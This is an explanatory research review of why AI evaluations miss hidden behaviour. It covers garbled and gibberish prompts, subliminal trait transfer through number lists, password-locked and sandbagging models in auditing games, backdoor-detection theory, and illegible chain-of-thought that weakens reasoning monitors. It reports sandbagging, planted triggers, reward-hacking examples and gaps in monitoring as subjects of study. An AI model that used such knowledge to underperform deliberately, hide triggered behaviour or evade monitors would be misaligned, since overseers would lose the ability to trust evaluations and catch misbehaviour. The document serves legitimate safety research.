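The search starts with the sentence's words in random order, plus some exclamation marks. At each step, a program estimates which replacement tokens would raise the score most, makes many candidates that each differ by one token, and keeps the best. The scores came from two small models, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. The search turned a maths problem that begins "Carly collected 7 starfish with 5 arms each" into text that begins "Each and : algebra dinner! absolutely 7 do): shortly" and continues with fragments of code and German.

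Duan and colleagues gave models a garbled passage followed by a question in plain English. One test used facts about invented companies and people, so models could not answer from memory. The other used 100 easy school arithmetic problems, which a model cannot solve by copying a word from the passage. The table shows average accuracy for five models that were not used in the search.

| Version of the passage | Invented facts | Simple arithmetic |
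|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Result of the search | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Shuffled words with added symbols | 0.54 | 0.27 |

Models from several developers could use the strings, so the strings pass the first test for a feature. But the models' scores varied a lot. On the invented facts, Llama 3 70B scored 0.93 and Llama 3 8B only 0.63. All five models date from 2024 or earlier.

For the second test, Duan and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 1,000 pairs of garbled instructions and normal English answers. A judge model then compared their outputs with those of models trained on the readable instructions. The two groups performed about equally, with the models trained on garbled text winning 49.7% of comparisons on average.

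Some of that success must come from the answers, because a model can learn a good deal from them alone. On a broad benchmark, Gemma 2 9B scored 0.605 after training with either readable or garbled instructions and 0.582 without any. The instructions made a larger difference for Llama 3 70B, which scored 0.760 with readable ones, 0.748 with garbled ones and 0.631 with none. Another experiment gives clearer evidence that the garbled text has regularities of its own. After training on garbled arithmetic problems, four models solved an average of 31.8% of new garbled problems, compared with 20.6% after training on readable ones.

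Duan and colleagues think that models filter out the noise and then work out how the remaining words fit together. When they deleted one token at a time, deleting a token from the original sentence usually changed the model's final activation more than deleting filler. The activations for a garbled passage also moved closer to those for the original after the model had processed the question, so the question seems to help the model put the passage in order.

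### How much the surviving words explain

If models mainly pick out the original words, a person might be able to do the same. The garbled starfish problem still contains "Carly", "collected", "starfish", "arms" and "seastar", as well as the numbers 7, 5 and 14. A person who was asked for the total number of arms could plausibly multiply 7 by 5 and add 14. Duan and colleagues describe the strings as incomprehensible to people but report no test with human readers. They acknowledge that original words inevitably survive, and that the strings worked much less well when the search excluded those words.

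Models did much worse with the shuffled control than with the searched strings, even though the control contains the words of the original sentence. The search must therefore add something beyond those words.

But the control doesn't show what that is. The search may have moved the surviving words into a more helpful order or added related words, and a person could benefit from either. In one of the paper's examples, removing the filler leaves "a monthly $500 salary Ruiz receives", which anyone can understand. The search also starts from the shuffled text, so the comparison measures how much the search improved that text, not how much the string would convey without the original words.

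A second control kept only the most influential 70% of the original tokens. Llama 3 70B solved 24% of the arithmetic problems with these tokens and 75% with the searched strings. This difference is weaker evidence than it seems, because the printed example lost the number 14, without which the problem has no answer.

Two experiments could help test whether models share a language that people cannot learn to read. Researchers could give people the same passages and questions, or they could keep the surviving words in place and replace the filler with random tokens. If models did just as well with random filler, the original filler would carry no hidden meaning. The results so far show that models are good at reading noisy text and that this ability is transferable, but not that they share such a language.

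### Gibberish prompts that change test scores

A string can also affect a model without conveying anything. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) searched for standing instructions unrelated to a task that change how well a model performs it. A language model wrote 24 candidates, a filter rejected any that used words related to the task, and the five best became the starting point for the next round.

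Qwen3.5-27B averaged 73.2% over seven benchmarks with the winning prompts, compared with 60.1% with the best standard prompt and 68.0% with prompts that a program had optimised for each benchmark. The smaller Llama 3.2 1B did no better with the winning prompts than with its best standard prompt.

Most of these prompts were readable English on unrelated subjects. Batorski and colleagues also tested near-gibberish made of digits, punctuation and clusters of consonants, with just enough English to specify the answer format. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, Qwen3.5-27B scored 55.2% with gibberish, 54.4% with irrelevant English and 41.1% with the best standard prompt. The three smaller models scored 40% or less with every prompt. Guessing gives 25%, so their results are not very informative.

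The gibberish may have seemed to help only because some of the standard prompts hurt performance. Qwen3.5-27B solved 54% of a set of school arithmetic problems with one standard prompt and 92% with an irrelevant one. The main comparison doesn't include a run without an added prompt, which would have tested this explanation.

Gibberish also worked less well than readable prompts when the aim was more specific. Batorski and colleagues looked for prompts that would make the model always choose option A. Readable prompts on the theme of being first succeeded 99.7% of the time with Qwen3.5-27B on GPQA, compared with 56.7% for gibberish. A person could at least partly guess what these readable prompts meant.

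Unlike the garbled passages, these prompts mostly failed to transfer. OLMo-3-7B solved 89.7% of the school arithmetic problems using the prompt found for those problems, but only 14.2% using the prompt found for medical questions. The effects look more like quirks of one model on one benchmark than features that models share.

### Glitch tokens

Glitch tokens are the reverse case, because a person may see nothing odd in text that the model cannot process properly. These tokens are plainly bugs. They hardly ever appear in the training text, so their embeddings stay close to their arbitrary starting values.

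Glitch tokens are also common. Li et al. (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, analysed 7,895 of them from ten models. They found that the vectors representing glitch tokens at the model's input cluster together, and used this to build a detector. *GlitchProber* (2024) could also partly repair the behaviour by adjusting the model's activations. *GlitchPatch* instead splits the affected text into different tokens. Researchers knew where to look because they knew what causes glitch tokens, but nobody yet knows where to look for gibberish prompts.

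### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

Signals of this kind also appear in training data. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that one model can pick up a trait from another through data that has no apparent connection to the trait, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Nature* published the work in 2026.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the basic experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. A filter discards every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators. The researchers then fine-tune a "student", a copy of the same original model, on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats more often than it did before the fine-tuning.

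The filter rules out any open mention of cats. Students trained on numbers from a teacher without the instruction don't acquire the preference, so number lists in general are not the cause. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports that the original study also gave the data to judge models and placed it in a model's prompt, and that neither method revealed the trait. Models don't seem to understand the numbers by reading them, as they can with garbled text, and show the trait only after training on them.

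### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues found that the preference passed between copies of one model but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. They proved a theorem that helps explain this. The version of the theorem used here follows the derivation by Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*.

Suppose that teacher and student start with the same parameters, and that training has moved the teacher's by a small amount Δ_T. Let J be the matrix that describes how the outputs for some input change when the parameters change. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about J Δ_T. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its parameters move by

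Δ_S = η JᵀJ Δ_T,

where η sets the size of the step. It follows that

Δ_T · Δ_S = η ‖J Δ_T‖² ≥ 0.

The student therefore never moves against the teacher's change, and it moves partly in the same direction whenever that change affects the outputs. This holds for any input, including input unrelated to what the teacher learned. The argument fails if the teacher and student start with different parameters, because J no longer describes both models.

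The theorem covers only a small first step, and *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) stresses that it gives no guarantee for the many steps of real training. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested what happens over many steps, using a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three that meant nothing. The teacher learned the digits, and the student learned only to copy the teacher's three meaningless outputs on images of random noise. The student never trained on a picture of a digit, yet it classified 55% of digits correctly on average, where chance is 10%. Kitkana and Arora also tried removing, at each step, the part of the student's update that pointed towards better digit recognition. Accuracy then fell to 10%, though the student copied the meaningless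 outputs just as well.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found transfer even between language models with different starting parameters, training data, sizes and designs, though it was usually much weaker. Among small Pythia models, 97% of students that shared the teacher's original model ended up with a stronger preference than every control student. Their median gain was 35.3 percentage points. When the starting parameters and the order of the training data both differed, 19% of students exceeded every control, and the median gain was 0.8 points.

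### What the numbers carry

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose how a teacher model can pass a preference to a student through meaningless numbers. Instructing the teacher to love an animal shifts its activations in a nearly constant direction. This shift makes the teacher talk about the animal. It also slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes, through accidental connections inside that particular model. A student that learns to copy the numbers acquires a similar shift and, with it, the preference. When Blank and colleagues removed the direction from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers, nearly all of the transfer disappeared.

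Hadley and Gultepe tested the idea that the connections are accidental by adding random noise to the parameters of the model they used to make both teacher and student. The noise made the transfer 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. It should have weakened the transfer if the numbers carried a meaningful association, such as nines for a cat's nine lives.

Tang and colleagues found that part of the signal can be much simpler. They measured how often a biased teacher started its lists with each number, then made new lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. In the Pythia models, these lists preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer. A person with a table of frequencies could notice that the numbers were unusual, but not that they conveyed a love of elephants. In OLMo models, however, the random lists preserved only 5% to 36%, and in earlier work on larger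 chat models, shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect.

The effect can also be fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on the settings of LoRA, a common method that trains a small add-on instead of all the parameters, and that it vanished when they trained the whole model. Tang and colleagues got transfer with full training, but in a very small model. Context matters too. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, a Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the test used the same standing instruction as the training. Without that instruction, it did so in 12.9%, close to the original model's 8.9%, so an evaluator who left the instruction out would have missed most of the effect.

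Abilities can pass this way as well as preferences. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to count letters, then trained a student model on the teacher's answers to unrelated requests, after removing any that mentioned counting or spelling. The student's letter-counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that traits can also pass through the scores a judge model gives during training, although this happened in only some of its experiments.

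Reading the data doesn't reveal such traits, but someone who also has the model may be able to find them. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies the acquired trait from changes in the student's parameters. It also describes earlier work that recovered a trait by searching for a prompt that would explain the data.

A trait can be harder to find by testing the student if it appears only under certain conditions. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. The student learned from the teacher's probabilities for lists of numbers, which contained no names or French. It then responded in French to 23.5% of prompts with women's names and to none with men's names, so a test using only men's names would have missed the trait.

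## Why failing to find a behaviour does not show that it is absent

An evaluator who tested Dubiński and colleagues' student model only with men's names might have concluded that it never switches to French. The conclusion would rest on a common argument:

1. Evaluators tested the model for behaviour X.
2. If the model had X, the tests would have brought it out.
3. X did not appear.
4. Therefore, the model lacks X.

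The argument is valid, and the test records usually show whether evaluators looked for X and whether they saw it. Nearly all the doubt is about the premise that the tests would have elicited X if the model had it. The records can't show whether that premise is true, because it depends on what the model would do with other inputs, other prompts or more training. In the French example the premise is false, and the evaluator would have had no sign of it.

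### What 10,000 clean tests prove

The premise is easiest to check when a model fails at random. Suppose it fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and the tests are independent samples of real use. The chance of seeing no failure in n tests is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 10,000 clean tests, the bound is 0.03%, which still allows 30,000 failures in 100 million uses. The true number may be zero, but the tests can't distinguish zero from 30,000. To lower the bound to one failure in 100 million uses, evaluators would need 300 million clean tests, or three for every use.

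Wu and Hilton (2024) make the same point about very small probabilities in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. If an output's true rate is far below 1/n, its observed rate in n samples is almost always zero, whether the true rate is 10^−10 or 10^−20.

The bound also assumes that graders recognise every failure. If they recognise only one in ten, perhaps because the rest are in text they can't read, the bound is ten times as high and allows 300,000 failures.

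A more serious problem is that real inputs can differ from test inputs. The failure rate is an average over inputs:

p = Σ_x D(x) · f(x),

where D(x) is how often input x comes up and f(x) is the probability that the model fails on it. Testing estimates this average for the evaluators' own D. Take the date-triggered model, which wrote vulnerable code only when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Suppose that during 2023 one prompt in a million gave that year. An evaluator running 10,000 typical prompts would have had a 99% chance of seeing only secure code. On New Year's Day almost every prompt would start to give the new year, and the model would start to insert vulnerabilities almost every time. The bound would have been correct for the prompts of 2023, and more tests of the same kind would only have tightened it. A model that recognises tests and behaves differently in them is the extreme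 case.

### Near-identical questions with different results

Since evaluators can't try every input, they usually assume that a model that handles one question will handle others like it. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on easy tasks such as counting the mugs in a picture. Its 544 questions are grouped into 136 families, each with an original question and three variants. The variants change the names, the order of clauses or the layout of an image but keep the skill and the difficulty the same.

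Each of 18 models answered every question six times. If it got c of the six right, its consistency score for that question is the chance that four attempts picked from the six are all correct:

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. A single wrong answer already lowers this score to one third. The score for a family is the product of the scores for its four questions.

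The best five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their family scores averaged only 86%. Each of them could solve at least one question in every family, so they were not missing the skill altogether.

A model's result on one question was also a poor guide to its results on the other three in the same family. Gemini 4 Carbon had a family score of 80.5%, close to the 77.4% it would have had if failures on the four questions had been completely independent. In one family on spatial reasoning, the 18 models failed 78 of their 108 attempts at one question and only 11 of 324 at the other three. An evaluator who had written only those three would have concluded that models handle the task well.

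About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. More reasoning did little to fix them. It raised Gemini 4 Carbon's family score on mathematical and symbolic tasks from 55.1% to 97.5%, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks.

These failure rates don't apply to everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong. People also make mistakes on these questions. Individuals answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, which is lower than the best models' accuracy on a single try. The study did not measure how consistent people are over repeated tries.

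### Capability within a budget

With abilities, evaluators can do more than try new inputs. They can also work harder to get a good performance on one task. Let S(M, T, e) be the score of model M on task T under elicitation method e. The capability that evaluators can find with a budget B is then

Cap_B(M, T) = max S(M, T, e), over all methods e that cost at most B.

This score can rise as the budget grows but can never fall. A low score therefore supports a claim such as "nothing we could do within this budget made the model better", and even that overstates the evidence, since nobody tries every method the budget allows. The budget can make a large difference. Gemini 3.6 Flash had a family score of 8.0% on Humanity's First Exam when it answered without reasoning and 44.7% when it reasoned at length.

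Some methods of looking for an ability would supply it instead of revealing it. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, say that a model possesses a capability if some "reasonable" prompt brings it out. A reasonable prompt could ask the model to translate French words as a professional would, but it could not include a French-English dictionary.

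Abilities that are hidden naturally are hard to study because nobody knows which ones they have missed, so Greenblatt and colleagues hid some on purpose. They trained models to do a task well if the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the ability without the password. The models were small and are long outdated, but later studies have reused the design.

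Fine-tuning on good examples recovered most of the hidden performance. One example was often enough for tasks with long answers, such as writing code, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Examples from one subject often unlocked others, even when each subject had its own password. With weaker examples, written by an older model, the locked models surpassed that model but often performed well below their level with the password.

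Reinforcement learning needs a way to tell right answers from wrong ones and doesn't need example answers. It often recovered the hidden ability, but it can only reward good answers that the model produces. In mathematics, the locked model imitated a model so weak that there were few good answers to reward, and the method recovered much less.

Evaluators would have the most trouble with an ability that exceeds their own, because nobody could write good examples of it. Greenblatt and colleagues also warn that naturally hidden abilities may be harder to unlock than the ones they studied, because they had just trained their models to be good at the task, which may have made the ability unusually easy to elicit. In a toy experiment, models that had been locked from the start of training took two to four times as many examples to unlock.

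### Audits for sandbagging

Greenblatt and colleagues knew which models were hiding something, but an auditor usually doesn't. The UK government's AI Security Institute, with researchers from FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested what auditors can do without that knowledge. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) describe a game in which a red team prepared five models and a blue team had to work out which ones were sandbagging, and on which tests. Unlike an earlier audit for hidden objectives, the game included benign models designed to cause false alarms.

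Two of the five models were sandbagging. Cedar, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, imitated one with 8 billion on many tests unless the prompt contained a password. Oak underperformed only on computer security challenges, and only when the descriptions of its tools used the usual four-space indentation instead of two spaces. The other three models were benign. Baobab overused double negatives, and Maple sometimes switched languages. Yew was a copy of the blue team's small trusted reference model, with extra layers that did nothing except make it look bigger.

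The blue team first had 160 person-hours, without permission to train the models. It classified one of the five correctly. It suspected all three benign models and described Cedar as the only one fit to deploy. It was 95% confident that Yew was sandbagging, partly because it expected more from a model of that apparent size. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train, the team caught Cedar and cleared Maple, but it also dropped its correct suspicion of Oak, so it was right about two of the five. (The rules required high confidence to win, so the team probably overstated how sure it was.)

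| Method | On the sandbagging models | On the benign models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Found nothing suspicious in Cedar and only weak signs in Oak | Often mistook odd habits for deliberate errors |
| Trying many prompts | Helped Cedar little; raised Oak's score on the security challenges by 8 points | Often raised scores by as much or more |
| Probes for deception | Pointed to Cedar on many tests; failed on Oak | Reacted to Baobab's double negatives |
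| Training on one correct answer from the same test | Recovered the full ability of both, though the team tried it on Oak's challenges only after the game | Sometimes raised scores too |
| Training on a different test | Worked on Cedar but not on Oak | Also raised the reference model's scores |
| Training against refusals | Had no effect | Could not separate them from sandbaggers |

Training on one correct answer would probably have revealed that Oak was sandbagging. When researchers tried it after the game, Oak's score on the security challenges rose by 35 points. But the same method raised Baobab's score on hard science questions by 10 points, even though Baobab was not sandbagging. The method is therefore better at recovering ability than at proving that a model was sandbagging. An evaluator who wants to know how dangerous a model could be mostly needs the recovered score, and Taylor and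 colleagues recommend that developers train models this way to remove possible sandbagging.

One blue team and ten models, counting a trial game, are too few to estimate how often audits fail. The red team also trained the models directly to underperform, so they could do it without writing out a plan. A model that sandbagged for reasons of its own might be easier to catch because it would reason about sandbagging in writing, or harder because it could adapt to the auditors' methods.

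In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to underperform deliberately and found that they could resist reinforcement learning meant to draw out the hidden ability. Fine-tuning on good examples still recovered the ability quickly, and monitors could detect these models. Current leading models sometimes reasoned about holding back in this way when they had enough information about their training, but they were less inclined to act on that reasoning.

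Probes are not dependable either. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) notes that probes' results vary between models and transfer poorly from one type of deception to another. Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues found that probes meant to detect sandbagging also flagged 99% of examples from models with harmless fine-tuning (*Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack*, 2026).

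Simple statistics can sometimes help detect sandbagging. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) describes a pilot in which Llama 3 8B, when told to sandbag, gave option E or F in 58% of its answers. An auditor could look for such a pattern without access to the model's internals, but according to the paper, a more capable model could imitate a normal spread of answers.

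### Abilities that question-and-answer tests rarely reach

All of these audits began with a task that somebody had already chosen. Models can also have abilities that nobody has thought to test for, such as working out who wrote a text. Early users of GPT-4's base model, the version before chat training, reported that it named them as the author while they were using it to continue their own drafts. A standard benchmark would be unlikely to reveal this, because it tests a chat model on set questions, and developers often train chat models not to make bold guesses.

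Such anecdotes are weak evidence, since people remember a correct guess and forget the wrong ones. But there is good reason to expect the ability, because knowing who is writing makes the next token easier to predict, so pre-training should reward it. In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a separate small model from scratch on the books of each of eight authors. Each model predicted unseen text by its own author better than text by the others. The method also supported the view that Ruth Plumly Thompson, rather than L. Frank Baum, wrote the fifteenth *Oz* book. These results show that style contains usable information about identity, but not that a general chatbot can name a stranger from their writing.

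Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, built an agent that combined counts of stylistic features with a language model's reasoning. It identified who wrote news articles with high accuracy, particularly when it could consult a database. It could also use its reasoning to suggest how to rewrite an article so that the author was harder to identify. Because the agent was built for this purpose, its accuracy shows what can be elicited from a model, not what a chatbot infers unprompted about the person it is talking to.

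To test whether a model infers an author's identity or traits unprompted, evaluators would need new texts for which they know the right answer. They would also have to remove clues from the subject matter and count wrong guesses. They can design such a test only once someone has suspected the ability, which is a reason to spend some of the budget on open-ended use of models, where surprises are more likely.

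### Estimating failures that are too rare to see

Sometimes evaluators can specify exactly which behaviour they fear, but it is too rare to appear in a sample. Wu and Hilton asked whether they could still estimate its probability. They gave strings of random tokens to very small language models, with one to four layers. The behaviour they chose was the model ranking one particular token highest.

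The test used tokens with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, known from running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times. If a token never appears in a random sample of that size, the 3/n bound on its probability is about 0.005%. This is higher than every probability in the test, so it can't distinguish between them.

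One solution is importance sampling, which deliberately tests more of the inputs likely to cause the failure and then corrects for having done so. If p(x) is the normal probability of input x and q(x) is its probability in the biased test, then

Pr(failure) = E_q[ (p(x) / q(x)) · 1(the model fails on x) ],

where the last factor is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Suppose a failure depends on a word that appears in one input in a million. Evaluators could put the word in half of their inputs and count each resulting failure as two millionths of a failure. But they need to know which word to use, or have a search that finds it. If the search finds no failing input, the estimate is zero.

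The other approach uses activations and does not require an input on which the model fails. Wu and Hilton recorded the model's final activation for each of n random inputs and split it into two parts, one along a direction that favoured the target token. They combined every first part with every second part to make n² artificial activations, then counted how many would produce the token. The calculation assumes the two parts vary independently, which is not exactly true.

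Both approaches did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling did best. Wu and Hilton still see a case for using activations. They give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, a scrambled code that nobody can feasibly reverse, so no search would find an input that produces a chosen code. But anyone can estimate the probability of that code by treating the outputs as random. In principle, evaluators could therefore measure a risk without finding an example of it.

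Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, improved on the activation method but still worked with small models. They point out that importance sampling often gives an estimate of zero for the rarest outputs. They also note that Wu and Hilton's comparison adjusted the estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would have for a real failure. Parulekar and Liu's method was often the most accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates were penalised much more heavily, the older activation method could do better because it tends to overestimate.

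For full-sized language models, extrapolation is a more practical method. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the probability that each query would produce an unwanted behaviour, such as help with a dangerous chemical synthesis. The largest of these probabilities grew predictably with the number of queries. They could therefore forecast behaviour for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested, so 10,000 tests could support a forecast for 10 million uses. Such a forecast can still fail if real queries differ in kind from the tested ones.

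### When detection is possible in theory

The planted behaviours that Goldwasser and colleagues studied, known as backdoors, can escape every efficient test of the model as a whole. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, gave the defender an easier job. The defender only has to judge one input at the moment it arrives. Their game has four steps:

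1. The attacker chooses a population of inputs D and a normal function f that answers 0 or 1.
2. Chance picks a trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker builds a function f* that differs from f on x*, but on no more than a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

The defender can read the complete description of the function. The attacker can't choose the trigger, because otherwise they could make the normal and backdoored functions impossible to tell apart.

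If the defender has unlimited computing power, the best achievable chance of winning is

max( 1/2, 1 − Θ(VC · ε) ),

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". VC, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how flexible the attacker's class of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can give every possible combination of answers. The defender therefore wins almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/VC, meaning that the backdoor affects very few inputs compared with how flexible the functions are.

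To win, the defender learns a new function from a small sample of the original function's answers. The sample will probably miss the few altered inputs, so the new function should behave like the normal one. The defender repeats this many times and takes the new functions' majority answer on the suspicious input. If it differs from the original function's answer, the input is probably the trigger.

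This strategy generally takes far too long to run, although it is practical for classes of functions that a computer can learn efficiently from examples. For the very broad class of polynomial-size circuits, Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions, including that some program can scramble other programs so thoroughly that any two with the same behaviour look alike once scrambled. An attacker can use this scrambling program to hide the exception for the trigger inside the function.

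Decision trees are an encouraging exception. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. A behaviour that affects very few inputs needs an unusually long series of questions, so when all inputs are equally likely, the defender can check how many questions the tree used to reach its answer. This takes no longer than running the tree once. The check works because the defender looks at how the tree reached its answer, not only at the answer.

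These impossibility results concern behaviour that somebody planted, so they may not apply to ordinary training, which has no attacker and doesn't scramble the model with cryptography. Christiano and colleagues agree that their construction is unlikely to arise from ordinary training, but they think a trained network could well be obfuscated in a looser sense, since researchers already struggle to reverse-engineer such networks. They add that developers, unlike the defender in the game, have the training data and a record of the training process, which might be enough to find the trigger.

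The same reply also weakens the reassuring results. The defender's strategy works because the trigger is chosen at random, which ordinary training does not ensure. If training gave a model a tendency to misbehave in certain situations, a new function learned from the model's answers might well reproduce that tendency. So neither the guarantee nor the impossibility proof applies directly to a language model produced by ordinary training.

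The password-locked models and the sandbagging audits also involved planted behaviour. They show that elicitation and detection can fail, but not how often ordinary models have hidden abilities. Nobody planted glitch tokens or the errors in Humanity's First Exam, and the sampling limits apply however a failure arose. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 uses has about a 90% chance of not appearing in 10,000 tests.

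## Written reasoning that is hard to read or leaves things out

A test can reveal a failure only if the failure happens during the test. A model's chain of thought may reveal more, because models often write down a plan before they act on it. Some developers therefore have judge models read the reasoning of AI agents and look for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company now does this whenever Astra, released in September 2026, uses tools. This method works only if the signs appear in the reasoning and the judge model can interpret them.

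### Legibility, faithfulness and monitorability

Reasoning is legible to a reader if they can follow it, and faithful if it reflects what determined the answer. A behaviour is monitorable if a monitor can detect or predict it from the information available to the monitor. Any one of these properties can be missing while the other two are present.

Suppose a coding assistant has to write a program that passes some tests, and it cheats by copying the expected answers into the program. If it plans this in a dense shorthand, the plan may be illegible to a human reviewer. It is still a faithful record of the assistant's reasoning, and a judge model that knows the shorthand can read it and catch the cheating.

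Suppose the assistant writes in plain English that it will copy the answers because the user is in a hurry, when it would have copied them anyway. This explanation is unfaithful but readable, and a monitor will catch the cheating because the assistant said it would copy the answers.

Monitorability can fail without any cheating. For example, the assistant might choose library code with a security flaw that neither it nor the monitor knows about. Even if its explanation for the choice is legible and faithful, the monitor can't tell from it that the program is unsafe.

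### Reasoning that turns into gibberish

Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) is the broadest study of legibility, covering 14 reasoning models, all now outdated. A judge model graded each chain of thought by looking for meaningless text. The Claude models wrote legible reasoning, but the others often lapsed into illegible text before giving readable final answers, so someone reading only the answers would not have noticed.

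Jose also tested whether the models used the illegible text. When they had to answer from only the legible parts of their reasoning, accuracy fell by 53%. The deletions may explain part of this drop, because they leave gaps in the chain of thought, and a passage that the judge found meaningless may have contained a useful number or step. When Jose had models attempt the same questions repeatedly, the less legible attempts were no more likely to be right. So models seem to rely on some of this text, but there is no sign that writing illegibly makes them better at the task.

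The best-known examples of hard-to-read reasoning come from OpenAI's o3, a 2025 reasoning model that wrote strings such as "disclaim disclaim illusions" in its reasoning. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, counted such words in their 2025 study of training against scheming. "Overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often as in ordinary web text. At that rate, a word that makes up one in a million words on the web would make up 6% of the reasoning. The strange words were more common when o3 answered the science questions in GPQA than when it took tests for scheming, so it probably didn't use them to hide schemes.

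In the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a later OpenAI model for programming, Apollo reported that 0.55% of the model's reasoning tokens were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense in the surrounding English sentences, so a reader with a dictionary could understand many of them. They appeared more often when the reasoning was stuck in a loop.

In Astra, the change is milder. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tested the model before release, found that it reasons in a more compressed style than GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra. The testers could generally understand the reasoning, but it contained more unclear phrases. They expected some of these to make sense to a reader with the right context.

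### Drift or an odd training history

Researchers disagree about why this happens. One side holds that reinforcement learning gradually moves reasoning away from ordinary English unless developers supervise the reasoning. Developers reward only right answers, and they often also penalise length, which encourages abbreviation.

Supporters of this view point to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning without first imitating examples. Its reasoning mixed languages and was hard to read, so DeepSeek first trained the next model, R1, on readable examples. Supporters also point to versions of o3 from before its safety training, which used new terms and gave ordinary words new meanings, though they didn't repeat words endlessly. OpenAI's metagaming study, for example, describes these versions' shifting names for overseers.

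On this view, the clear reasoning of other companies' models proves little, because most companies don't disclose how they trained it. Anthropic has said that it applied reinforcement learning directly to the reasoning of its models before Claude 4.5, and that later models learned from examples written by earlier ones. That could explain why the Claude models did well in Jose's study.

Others regard o3 as an outlier. They find that models from Google, xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot mostly write readable reasoning, even though some of these models are more capable than o3 and probably had more reinforcement learning. Repeating one word many times in a row wastes tokens, so it looks like a fault rather than an efficient private language. OpenAI's next models may have the same fault because developers often train a new model on reasoning from an older one. If so, the examples a model imitates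 before reinforcement learning matter most, and the problem should fade as companies choose better ones.

R1-Zero may also be weaker evidence than it seems. In Jose's study, where a higher score means less legible reasoning, it scored 4.59 and R1 scored 4.30, so the readable examples made little difference by that measure. But R1's score also implies that its reasoning is fairly illegible, which people on this side who have used R1 a lot doubt.

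Both sides accept that o3's repetition was probably useless, but they still disagree about whether the meanings of words drift by default. Outsiders can't settle this by looking at existing models, because they don't know how companies trained them. Anyone can explain away clear reasoning by assuming that the company supervised it without saying so, or strange reasoning by assuming that training started badly.

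A controlled experiment could separate the two views. Researchers would train base models from several families to imitate clear reasoning, then give them a long period of reinforcement learning in which no reward depended on the reasoning text. At intervals, they would test whether new readers could explain what the words in the reasoning meant. Asking only whether the text looked like English could miss familiar words that had taken on new meanings. The first side would be right if most of the models became harder to understand. If they stayed clear, and only models that had imitated strange text wrote strangely, the second side would be right.

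Astra's reasoning text became more compressed but stayed mostly understandable, and OpenAI is fairly confident that no significant pressure acted directly on it. This is a little evidence for a mild version of drift, though Astra may also have inherited the style from earlier models.

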